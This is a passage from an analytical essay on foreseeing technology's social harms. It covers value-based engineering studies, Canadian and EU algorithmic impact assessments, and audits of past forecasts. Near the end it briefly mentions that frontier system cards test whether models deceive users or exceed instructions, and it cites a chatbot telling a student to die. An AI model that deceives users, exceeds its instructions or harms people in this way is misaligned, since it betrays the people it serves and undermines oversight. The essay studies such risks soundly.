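In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann used the same students' answers to compare the three theories. The utilitarian question produced the most value ideas, 583 of 1,264, compared with 386 for virtue ethics and 295 for deontology. But many of the utilitarian ideas repeated a few popular values, such as health and privacy. The number of different values was almost equal, with 78 for utilitarianism, 79 for virtue ethics and 74 for deontology.

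Virtue ethics contributed the ideas the students were least likely to have otherwise. Of the 47 virtues they mentioned, 44 came up in answer to the virtue question. For instance, they worried that telemedicine patients would become impatient, and that couriers would lose healthy ambition because they had so little contact with other people.

The case for deontology is weaker. Students often used it to repeat values they had already listed, and more than half named privacy. Still, 57 per cent of their deontological ideas, the highest share for any theory, concerned things that are good in themselves, such as freedom and equality. Deontology also produced few ideas. Students always used it last, but the order can't fully explain the low number, because deontology also produced the fewest ideas in a pilot study that gave each theory to a different group.

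All three questions produced few ideas about society or the environment. About half of the value ideas concerned individuals, a tenth concerned social values, and about 1 per cent concerned the environment. Hardly anyone considered the electronic waste from talking toys. This is a serious weakness in a method for predicting harm to society. A team could partly correct it by adding institutions, such as schools and hospitals, to its list of stakeholders and answering the questions for each.

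### A teddy bear and a child's courage

The students who worked on the bear had to imagine being product managers at the toy company Fisher-Price, planning a bear that would talk with children aged two to nine. Eleven of the 24 named courage as a virtue the bear could affect. One fear was that a child who always had a digital companion would lose courage.

The table shows how a team might turn this fear into a requirement. The harm and the value come from the study, and the rest is an illustration.

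| Step | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | A child who is used to the bear's company becomes afraid to do things without it |
| Core value | Courage |
| Specific quality | Willingness to join other children's games without the bear |
| Requirement | The bear must not make children more reluctant to join in |
| Threshold | After eight weeks, the share of children who won't join a game within ten minutes is less than 10 percentage points higher than among children with an ordinary teddy |
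| Threat | The bear keeps starting conversations, so the child seldom plays with anyone else |
| Control | The bear never speaks first, and stops talking after 20 minutes a day |

A tester can check the control in an afternoon with a stopwatch, but checking the threshold is much harder. Suppose a fifth of children are normally reluctant to join in and the bear makes no difference. The company would need about 200 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with the usual 5 per cent risk of error, that any increase is below 10 percentage points.

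A company in a hurry may test only the control, but a bear that falls silent on time could still make children timid. The bear would then have met the requirement in the register without anyone having measured the harm listed there. Even the larger trial would miss effects that appear only when most children in a class own a bear, such as the exclusion of those who don't.

### Western theories and conflicting values

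The method uses Western versions of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, although the standard is international. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that most cultures have some idea of a virtuous person, such as the *junzi* in Confucian ethics, and that every culture has duties it values. They also require a fourth question, based on a philosophy from the region where the system will operate.

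The reply is only partly convincing. Two traditions can both value good character but disagree about whether a good daughter puts her own wishes or her parents' first. The Vienna telemedicine project did not use the fourth question, so it offers no evidence of how well the question works. The students came from many countries, but they learned the same three theories in one course. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* proposes repeating the exercise in a more collectivist culture to see whether people there would name more social values.

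Another objection is that values conflict. Spiekermann and Winkler rank them using the ideas of the German philosopher Max Scheler, who believed that values have a natural order. He thought higher values last longer, satisfy people more deeply and depend less on other values. Respect among doctors therefore ranks above the efficiency of a database, because efficiency is good only for the sake of something else.

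This helps with easy cases, but many conflicts are between two high values. Suppose a child tells the bear that an adult at home has hurt her. Protecting her safety might require the company to store the recording and alert someone, while protecting her privacy would require it to store nothing. Scheler's order doesn't clearly favour either. In the telemedicine project, the researchers recommended prioritising knowledge sharing among doctors, but the chief executive chose equality among patients, which implied a different service.

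IEEE stresses that, under the standard, teams document such trade-offs so that individual engineers don't settle them unseen, based on their own preferences. If the bear's makers decide not to store recordings and a child comes to harm, a written record lets others find out who made that decision and why, though it can't show that the decision was right.

### When managers reject the findings

Some organisations have started to use value-based engineering. The city of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply the method to its online portal for residents. In 2025, a research project on cultured meat and seafood used it in an ethical impact assessment, and a European Defence Agency white paper recommended it for designing systems. No published study appears to have followed a project under the standard to see which predicted harms occurred.

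Managers who adopt the method can still reject its findings. A year into the project, the telemedicine company's chief executive learned that rating doctors could breed distrust and envy among them. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, he did not want to hear it. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which eventually refused to cooperate, and he abandoned the ratings.

The warning that the company could lose doctors' support was good, and heeding it might have saved a year. But it is weak evidence that the method predicts well, because the researchers had a list of 214 possible harms and wrote about this one after it had proved relevant. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that a company should use the method early, while it is still open to changing its mission, or when serious ethical trouble has made it ready for radical change. That excludes many established companies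 with a profitable product. The method requires executives to sign their priorities, which may embarrass them into taking more care, but they also decide whether to use it.

Bednar tested whether finding harms changes decisions by asking the students whether they would invest in their product. After the roadmap, about 90 per cent of those working on the courier app or the bear said yes. After the three ethical analyses, only 50 to 60 per cent did. All 18 telemedicine teams found possible harms, yet 15 would still have invested in an improved version. Some teams weighed harms against benefits, but others considered only the benefits, or ignored their own analysis and wrote about the platform's great future.

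In a follow-up, 31 new students analysed the courier app using one theory each. Before the analysis, 21 said they would invest, and afterwards ten did. When Bednar asked them to assume that the company had adopted all their suggested improvements, about nine in ten said they would invest. Nobody had tested whether those improvements would work, and the students didn't have to pay for them.

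## Writing an algorithmic impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying a system's effects, rating them and proposing ways to reduce them before deciding whether to deploy it. A register of values and requirements mainly helps the people who build a system, while an impact assessment also lets outsiders see why an organisation thought the system was safe enough to use.

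Governments had assessed the environmental effects of dams and motorways for decades before anyone applied the idea to software. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies, partly so that affected communities could test what agencies claimed about their systems. Canada's federal government now requires them for automated decision systems that its departments have developed or bought since April 2020.

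Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how much can go wrong. The department pays employment insurance and must recalculate a claim when it receives new information about the claimant's earnings. About 300,000 recalculations come up each year, and more than 1.7 million did in the pandemic. It planned to use a machine learning model to sort a backlog of old claims by whether the benefit should rise, fall or stay the same. The department would close the claims with no predicted change, apart from random spot checks, and officers would work on the rest.

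### From description to review

Some governments first check whether a system needs a full assessment. Under the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, a team fills in the long form only if a manager tells it to after reading a shorter one. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a draft law that any country could adopt, instead lists systems that always need an assessment and systems that never do.

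The team then describes the system, including the decision it affects, the data it uses and what staff will do with its output. A poor description leaves out the staff. For example, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) concerns a tool that summarises the medical records in disability claims. The department emphasises that the tool makes no decisions and that employees always review the information. But the tool would still affect a decision if the summary omitted a doctor's letter and a busy employee read only the summary.

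Next, the team lists the people the system could affect, ideally with their help. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends talking to the people most likely to be affected, preferably while the project is still an idea, and argues that even an organisation without a large technical team can do this. Employment and Social Development Canada consulted its lawyers, privacy office and other colleagues, but nobody outside the federal government. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many people claim employment insurance because they have lost their jobs.

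Rating the harms means estimating how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Multiplying the two can mislead, because it treats a certain loss of $5 the same as a 1 per cent chance of losing $500, although only the second could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

In the insurance assessment, the department rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none because the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90 per cent, the only relevant number in the assessment. This could mean that the model finds 90 per cent of the unchanged claims, in which case an officer wastes some time on the other 10 per cent. Or it could mean that 90 per cent of the claims the model labels unchanged are in fact unchanged. In that case, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. The department recognised that the worst mistake would be to close the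 claim of someone entitled to more money, but it did not estimate how many people this would happen to or how much they would lose.

Its other explanations are weaker. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects would be brief and reversible, why people's rights would hardly suffer, and why their equality, dignity and privacy would not suffer. It used a similar passage, about freeing officers for more important claims, to explain the low ratings for both health and ecosystems.

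For each serious risk, the team proposes a remedy, says who is responsible for it and explains how to tell whether it works. The department's spot checks could catch some wrongly closed claims. An officer would also recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it, but this helps only people who suspect a mistake. Some of the department's answers contradict each other. It reported that the system would exchange data with other IT systems, then claimed credit for using the information in a system with no connection to any other.

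Somebody senior then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that person should not be a manager whose targets depend on the launch. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology makes the decision partly automatic by refusing approval to any system that scores 20 points or fewer. However, its assessors award points for features such as a clearly documented purpose and a monitoring plan, so a harmful system with thorough paperwork could score well.

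Publishing an assessment lets outsiders look for mistakes, if it contains enough detail to check. In its assessment of software that helps process immigration applications, Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), warned that it might keep the system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Fraudsters could exploit published rules, but if the rules are secret, a lawyer can't tell whether one of them works against applicants from a particular country.

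The last step is to review the assessment after deployment and whenever the system changes. Without these reviews, the team would be treating its first guesses as facts. Before launch, the team should decide which results would make it change or withdraw the system, because after launch it will be tempted to explain bad results away.

### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for the federal government. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, updated in May 2026, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments answer them at the start of the design phase and again before a system goes into use, and they publish the second version of their answers.

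The risk questions fall into six areas. The examples below paraphrase the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Have clients, journalists or auditors already complained about the existing service? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a manual alternative if the system fails for a long time? |
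| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Could any of its variables stand in for a protected characteristic, such as race? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does it concern benefits, immigration, law enforcement or something else? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How hard would the effects be to reverse? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Do the training data represent the clients? |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |

Oddly, these weights let data count for more than impact. A system with the worst possible answers about its decision and its impact would get 60 points, or 36 per cent of the maximum. It would rank as a moderate risk unless it gained points elsewhere.

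The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This rule is strict on the mitigation questions, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient on the risk questions, where a team that hasn't looked into a danger gets the same score as one that looked and found nothing.

A department can earn up to 77 points for its answers about mitigation, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 are for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. If it earns at least 62 of these points (80 per cent), it can deduct 15 per cent from its raw impact score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing.

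A system with a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent of the maximum, keeps that score and counts as high impact if it has 61 mitigation points. One more point reduces its score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which counts as moderate. Measures other than consultation are worth 67 points, so a department can earn this deduction without any points for consultation.

The final percentage determines the system's level, and the level determines the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The main duties are as follows.

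| Level | Score | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | A general explanation on a website. No expert review, and the system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Expert review, notice to the public that the decision is automated, and an explanation to anyone refused a benefit. The system may still decide without a human |
| III, high | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision, staff complete training, and the head of the department approves the system |
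| IV, very high | 76–100% | Stricter expert review and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments have some duties at every level, such as consulting their lawyers before development, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge a decision. They also have to say whether the project needs new legal authority. Asking this is a sensible precaution after Robodebt, but ministers in that case received a wrong answer, so it helps only if somebody checks the answer.

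In the questionnaire, departments describe the positive effects they expect on "clients and Canadian society", but no question covers negative effects on society as a whole. The questions about harm concern individuals, groups of clients, staff and ecosystems. A department could answer all of them accurately without mentioning a feedback loop or an effect on people who never apply for the service.

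### Scoring a rent supplement

Suppose a department that helps poor tenants with their rent wants a program to read applications and advise officers which ones to refuse. Two teams assess the program, one in a hurry and one with care. The example uses point values from version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which the insurance assessment also used. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 description of the tool gave the maximum as 126 points.

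| Answer | Hasty team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program, the service would be slow | 2 | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 | 1 |
| The program advises an officer | 2 | 2 |
| It uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 | 6 |
| Its data come from several sources | 4 | 4 |
| It connects to other IT systems | 4 | 4 |
| Security, control and collection of the data | 4 | 4 |
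| Effects on rights, on dignity and privacy, and on ecosystems | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility of the effects | 1 | 3 |
| Duration of the effects | 1 | 3 |
| Effects on health | 1 | 3 |
| Effects on economic interests | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | **39** |

The questions in the last five rows give one point for the mildest answer and four for the worst. The hasty team chose the mildest every time, on the theory that an officer can always correct a mistaken refusal. The careful team talked to tenants and learned that people who miss two months' rent often lose their homes before an appeal succeeds. (For simplicity, both teams answered no to every other question about risk, including whether the clients were vulnerable.)

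The hasty team's 30 points are 24 per cent of the maximum, so the program is at Level I and needs no expert review. The careful team's 39 points are 31 per cent, which is Level II. If the hasty team changed only its answer about economic interests, from the mildest to the worst, its score would rise to 33 points, just over 26 per cent, and the program would move up to Level II. Whether an expert reviews the program can therefore depend on one opinion held by people who want to launch it.

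The hasty team gave the same answers as Employment and Social Development Canada, which also scored 30. An earlier set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from that department, apparently for the same insurance system, gave the system only 27 points but put it at Level II, which is possible only if the maximum score was then below 108. The later assessment found slightly more risk, yet the system dropped to a level that required no expert review. The secretariat had most likely raised the maximum by adding questions on which other systems could score more.

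### Duties in the European Union

European law contains two relevant assessments, but only one is compulsory as of December 2026. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out its safeguards. If the risk would remain high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

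Because the duty depends on personal data, the assessment tends to concentrate on the people whose data a system processes. A school with a homework chatbot would have to consider what happens to pupils' late-night conversations with it, but could easily overlook parents who lose childcare when the homework club closes because of the chatbot.

The other duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. It will apply to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use certain high-risk systems. It will also apply to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk in life and health insurance. Before first using a system, these organisations have to describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do to those groups. They also have to explain how people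 will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how anyone can complain. They then notify a regulator of the results.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the Article 27 assessment for being a self-assessment with few rules of procedure. An organisation could meet the deadline and fill in every box while leaving out the people most likely to object.

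The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July, postponed the start of the duties for the high-risk uses covered by Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives December 2027 and notes that the Act's bans on certain practices already apply. High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

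| Assessment | Who has to do it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk | In force |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
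| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, for systems that make or support administrative decisions | In force |

A bank that launches an AI credit-scoring system in Paris this month will therefore almost certainly need the first assessment, but not yet the second.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, explains how an organisation can assess the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and societies throughout the system's life, covering benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. It is broader than the data protection assessment and, in principle, better suited to societal consequences. But it contains guidance, not requirements, so an organisation can choose how much of it to follow.

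### How well the assessments work

Canada has the most useful public record, since departments have to post their results on the government's Open Government Portal. The portal includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the border app that recognised proof of vaccination. The government does not appear to publish a running total. The OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* reports that officials compiled a wider register of federal AI systems from these assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament. Many systems in such a register would not need an assessment because they don't affect decisions about anyone's rights or benefits, so comparing the two lists can't show how many departments have broken the rules.

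The quality of the assessments varies, as the official in charge of the tool acknowledged in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which examined the process in 2024. Departments assess themselves, and they can do so quickly. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* web page (version 0.10.0) gives a minimum of 35 minutes for about 80 questions, or about 26 seconds each.

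When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted people inside and outside government about its directive, they called for stronger oversight, a public register, and assessments that were better and easier to find. The Secretariat has acted on some of this criticism. Under its *Text changes to the Directive*, departments now have to publish an assessment on the portal before a system goes into use and have it approved again at each scheduled review. The 2025 questions also require more explanation, such as why a department didn't consult the people a system will harm. But the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* left the scoring method to later reviews.

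Expert review should catch the worst mistakes, at least from Level II upwards. For IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists at the foreign ministry checked both the immigration department's assessment and the quality of its model. They had not helped build the model, though they worked for the same government. Departments can also choose academics or researchers from charities and trade unions as reviewers, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends consulting the groups affected where possible. Such outsiders would be more likely to question a system's purpose, not just its accuracy.

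No published study appears to show that a Canadian assessment has stopped a system or substantially changed one. Such cases would be hard to find in the public record, because departments have to publish only the final version, shortly before launch. If a team drops a project because of its result at the design stage, or a manager reads a draft and asks for a safer design, the public will probably never hear about it. Publishing the first assessment with the final one would at least show which answers had changed.

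Canada now has a procedure for impact assessments, but a department can still complete one poorly. The insurance department had a long list of questions and a legal reason to answer them, yet it gave the same explanation for unrelated ratings. This suggests that whoever approved the document either did not read it closely or did not mind the repetition.

### Impacts and harms

Even careful assessments face a more basic criticism. In a 2021 paper on the history of impact assessment, Metcalf and colleagues argued that assessors construct "impacts". People suffer harms, such as losing a home or living in fear of the police. An assessor can't record these harms directly on a form, so somebody chooses a measurable substitute, and the organisation becomes accountable for that substitute.

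If an assessor measures airport noise as a 24-hour average, for example, the airport could replace a few loud afternoon flights with a quieter one at three in the morning. The measured impact would fall without anyone lying, but thousands of people would start waking up every night. Residents who had helped choose the measure would probably have asked for one that counted interrupted sleep.

Algorithmic impact assessments are at an earlier stage than environmental ones, and their measures are less settled. A fraud detector that wrongly accuses the same share of every demographic group could still ruin many lives, but an assessment might miss this harm if it only compares error rates between groups, which engineers already know how to do. Metcalf and colleagues want the people who may be harmed to help decide what counts as an impact, because otherwise the choice falls to those who build,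 buy or regulate the system.

The public can mistake an assessment's score for a finding about a system's effects. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* tells applicants that an assessment "concluded that the tool has little to no impact on Canadians". "Little to no impact" is also the official name for Level I, the rating for systems that score no more than a quarter of the available points. Officials may have had good reasons to think the passport tool harmless, but a member of the public would read the sentence as a finding about people's lives, when it may be only the label for a range of scores that the department gave itself.

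The usual reply is that a flawed public record is better than none, because other people can contest it. The AI Now Institute originally proposed assessments for a similar reason, and some evidence supports it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments as his main public source on how the government automates decisions about his clients. The insurance assessment also supports the reply. Anyone can see that the department contradicted itself about its connections to other systems, because it had to publish its answers.

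I find this reply convincing as a reason to keep the assessments, but it doesn't answer Metcalf and colleagues' argument. A lawyer can challenge an answer on the form more easily than the choice of questions, and may also have no one to complain to. The European Law Institute's model rules are stronger here than the Canadian ones because they include a supervisory authority and a section on complaints and legal protection. A bad record can also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have asked questions.

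### What frontier AI developers assess before release

The companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models write a different kind of assessment, usually called a system card. The system cards for leading models in 2026 mostly cover dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or biology, and how well the company's safeguards prevent misuse. They also cover the model's own behaviour, such as whether it deceives users or goes beyond its instructions. Testers can measure many of these things before release, and the results are often far more detailed than anything on a government form.

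The reports contain much less about slow effects on society, such as fewer jobs for new graduates or weaker writing skills among schoolchildren. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, helps explain why. The risks that the company tracks most closely must, among other things, be measurable and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and a gradual decline in hiring is neither instantaneous nor impossible to remedy. Developers study some of these effects separately. Anthropic, for example, has published an economic index since 2025 that tracks how people use its models for work, but those data come from models already in use. Predicting the effects before release would be harder for a general-purpose model than for a benefits system, because the developer doesn't know which schools, banks and employers will adopt the model or what they will use it to replace.

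## How often predictions of social consequences come true

Every method of prediction, from a list of harms to a published impact assessment, depends on people being able to foresee at least some of a technology's effects on society. To test whether they can, someone has to record predictions and later count how many come true. Hardly anyone has done this for software, but historians, social scientists and auditors of construction projects have checked other kinds of forecasts.

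### Scoring an assessment

Suppose an assessment lists 20 harms. Five years after launch, six of them have occurred, along with four unlisted harms. The assessment's precision, the share of listed harms that occurred, is 6/20, or 30 per cent. Its recall, the share of harms that occurred that it had listed, is 6/10, or 60 per cent.

Either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A list of 200 harms that included all ten would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 5 per cent. Something similar happened to American companies' warnings about cybersecurity. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that these warnings used to be associated with later breaches. After the securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began to mention the risk regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened.

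Scorers also tend to overestimate recall, because calculating it requires knowing every harm that occurred, and they may miss the same slow harms that the assessors overlooked. Both figures count a leaked password and a lost home as one harm each, so a team may want to score severe harms separately.

If a team states probabilities, it can use the Brier score. For each harm, the scorer takes the stated probability *p*, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the harm occurred, 0 if it didn't) and squares the difference. The score is the average over all *N* harms:

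Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]/N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Here is how two teams might have scored on their predictions about the school's homework chatbot.

| Prediction for the first two years | Cautious team | Alarmed team | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The homework club closes | 40% | 90% | Yes |
| The gap between homework and test marks grows by five points | 70% | 90% | Yes |
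| The school passes a private conversation to a social worker | 20% | 90% | No |
| Pupils ask a third fewer questions in class | 30% | 90% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.145** | **0.41** | |

The alarmed team would have scored better, 0.25, by giving every harm a 50 per cent chance. Both teams would have had the same precision and recall, because they listed the same four harms.

A score means little without a baseline. In the example with 20 harms, a forecaster who gave every harm a 30 per cent chance would score 0.21 without knowing which ones were more likely. A team has to beat that score to show that its analysis helped.

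### Why most predictions escape scoring

Many predictions are too vague to be wrong. For example, "The tool may affect vulnerable tenants" will be true almost whatever happens. Luu, a software engineer, checked the accuracy of well-known futurists' predictions and found most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to score.

Other predictions have no deadline, so their defenders can always say that it is too early to judge them. One panel that graded old forecasts needed the grade "Not Yet" for things that might still happen.

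Merton's self-defeating predictions are also hard to score, because nobody can observe the harm that a heeded warning prevented. Vanston, who chairs a forecasting firm and so has an interest in defending forecasts, writes that "the best forecasts are often never borne out". The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes judging a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions instead of by its accuracy. But someone still has to show that the decision was better, and a false alarm can change a decision as easily as a good warning can.

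A team can preserve some of the evidence by making its predictions conditional. A bank might write, "If we launch without a cap on interest, the gap in default rates will widen by at least four points." If it then adds the cap, it can check the prediction against a competitor that launched without one. A team can also check a prediction when managers ignore its warning, as the chief executive of the telemedicine company did when he went ahead with ratings that doctors disliked. But a fair count would require someone to also record the ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong.

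### Forecasts of technology

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of Americans' predictions with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical experts were at most slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the particular subject didn't improve accuracy.

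Later studies mostly test predictions about machines. In 1967 the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright asked a panel to grade these forecasts for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Open Philanthropy, the eight panellists independently gave each forecast one of five grades, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay".

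Fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" came true, although about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication did. If "very likely" means a probability of 80 per cent and exactly half of the forecasts came true, the Brier score is 0.34 (0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8²), where lower is better. Because fewer than half came true, Kahn and Wiener's score on that reading was slightly worse. They would have scored 0.25 by giving every innovation a 50 per cent chance.

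Military forecasters have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. In a 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at 76 per cent or more, depending on what counts as accurate. But armed forces decide which equipment to pay for, so some of these forecasts may have come true partly because they guided purchases, and nobody has that much control over how a society reacts to a technology such as a chatbot.

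*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Both findings are a problem for assessing social harm, because most of the methods use stories and opinions and many of the effects take years to appear.

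### Social scientists against simple statistics

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the largest direct test of whether experts can predict social change, which took place during the pandemic. Teams of researchers received monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast some or all of these measures for the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, some of them returning, forecast the remaining six months with newer data.

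The organisers compared the forecasts with three crude methods that need no knowledge of society. One used the historical average, another extended a straight line through past data, and the third, a random walk, started from the latest figure and added changes of the kind seen in the past. The organisers also asked 802 members of the public to make forecasts from the same data.

In the first tournament, the social scientists beat all three crude methods on only one of the 12 measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all of racial or gender bias, but a straight-line projection was much more accurate than the social scientists on political polarisation. Overall, the social scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public, though they did better on four of the 12 measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation.

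Teams were more accurate if they had published research on the subject, had entered a forecasting tournament before, or used a simple model. About half the teams used no data, only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that used past data beat the public. The experts' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so a manager who trusts the most confident adviser is probably making a mistake.

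The pandemic made the year unusually hard to forecast, and teams did much better once they had data from its first months. The task also differed from assessing a product. To forecast next year's polarisation, a team has to foresee everything that could affect it, including elections and disease. To assess a new ranking system, a team only has to predict how much higher polarisation will be with the system than without it. That may be easier, just as a doctor may know what a drug does to blood pressure without knowing what a patient's blood pressure will be next June. But the prediction is harder to check, because nobody observes the same country both with and without the system.

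### Checking impact statements afterwards

Auditors have returned to finished construction projects to compare their environmental impact statements with what happened. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions about 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could check only 488 (56 per cent) because the rest were too vague, lacked data or depended on timing. Of the predictions they could check, 79 per cent were accurate or nearly so.

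Only 383 of the 865 predictions, or 44 per cent, demonstrably came true or nearly did, so the same figures can support a gloomier summary. The auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, which suggests that the lists of effects were fairly complete. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly reports that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether, but often misjudge its size and tend not to admit how uncertain they are.

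The audit closest to social prediction concerns the construction of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast. *Auditing the Socio-economic Impacts of a Major Construction Project* (Chadwick and Glasson, 1999) used eight years of monitoring that the developer had paid for. Sixty per cent of the audited predictions fell within the predicted range or within 20 per cent of the predicted value. One in seven was wrong by more than 50 per cent. The predictions were not consistently too high or too low, so the developer doesn't seem to have systematically played down the effects.

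Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports a less favourable audit, a 1991 review by R. C. Buckley of 181 Australian impact statements, which found that their predictions were less than 50 per cent accurate. It also quotes the ecologist Joanne Treweek, who says a lack of monitoring has held back better methods of prediction.

When predicting social consequences, builders of roads and power stations have advantages that software developers lack. A power station stays in one place, its workforce is planned in advance, and its builders can learn from earlier stations. An algorithmic system can change every week and spread to users its developers never considered. No published study appears to have checked a set of algorithmic impact assessments against later events, so it is not known whether they would come closer to the British result or the Australian one.

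### What companies warned investors about

The nearest thing to such a check uses company filings instead. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that could affect a decision to buy or sell their shares, including risks from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered incidents from three public databases and matched them with the companies' filings. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's disclosures before and after the incident. They used the 24 risk types in MIT's repository and had language models do most of the classification.

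Companies' filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 45 per cent of cases, which is a measure of recall. The rate was 67 per cent for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent for harms to social systems, such as the news media and democratic processes.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

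The standard for a match was generous. Nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even if a warning about any AI harm had counted as a match for every incident, 26 per cent of the incidents would have had no match.

The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so these figures don't measure how well companies foresee harm. Alphabet's staff may have known what a change in ranking could do to a small newspaper and reasonably concluded that shareholders wouldn't care. The 2 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that companies lacked incentives to disclose harms than that they failed to foresee them. The study also can't show what share of the warnings came true, because it starts from incidents and doesn't count the disclosed risks that never led to one.

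*The AI Model Risk Catalog* suggests that researchers focus disproportionately on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency. Together these account for less than 15 per cent of recorded incidents, though incident databases tend to miss slow harms.

### Experiments with technologies that don't exist yet

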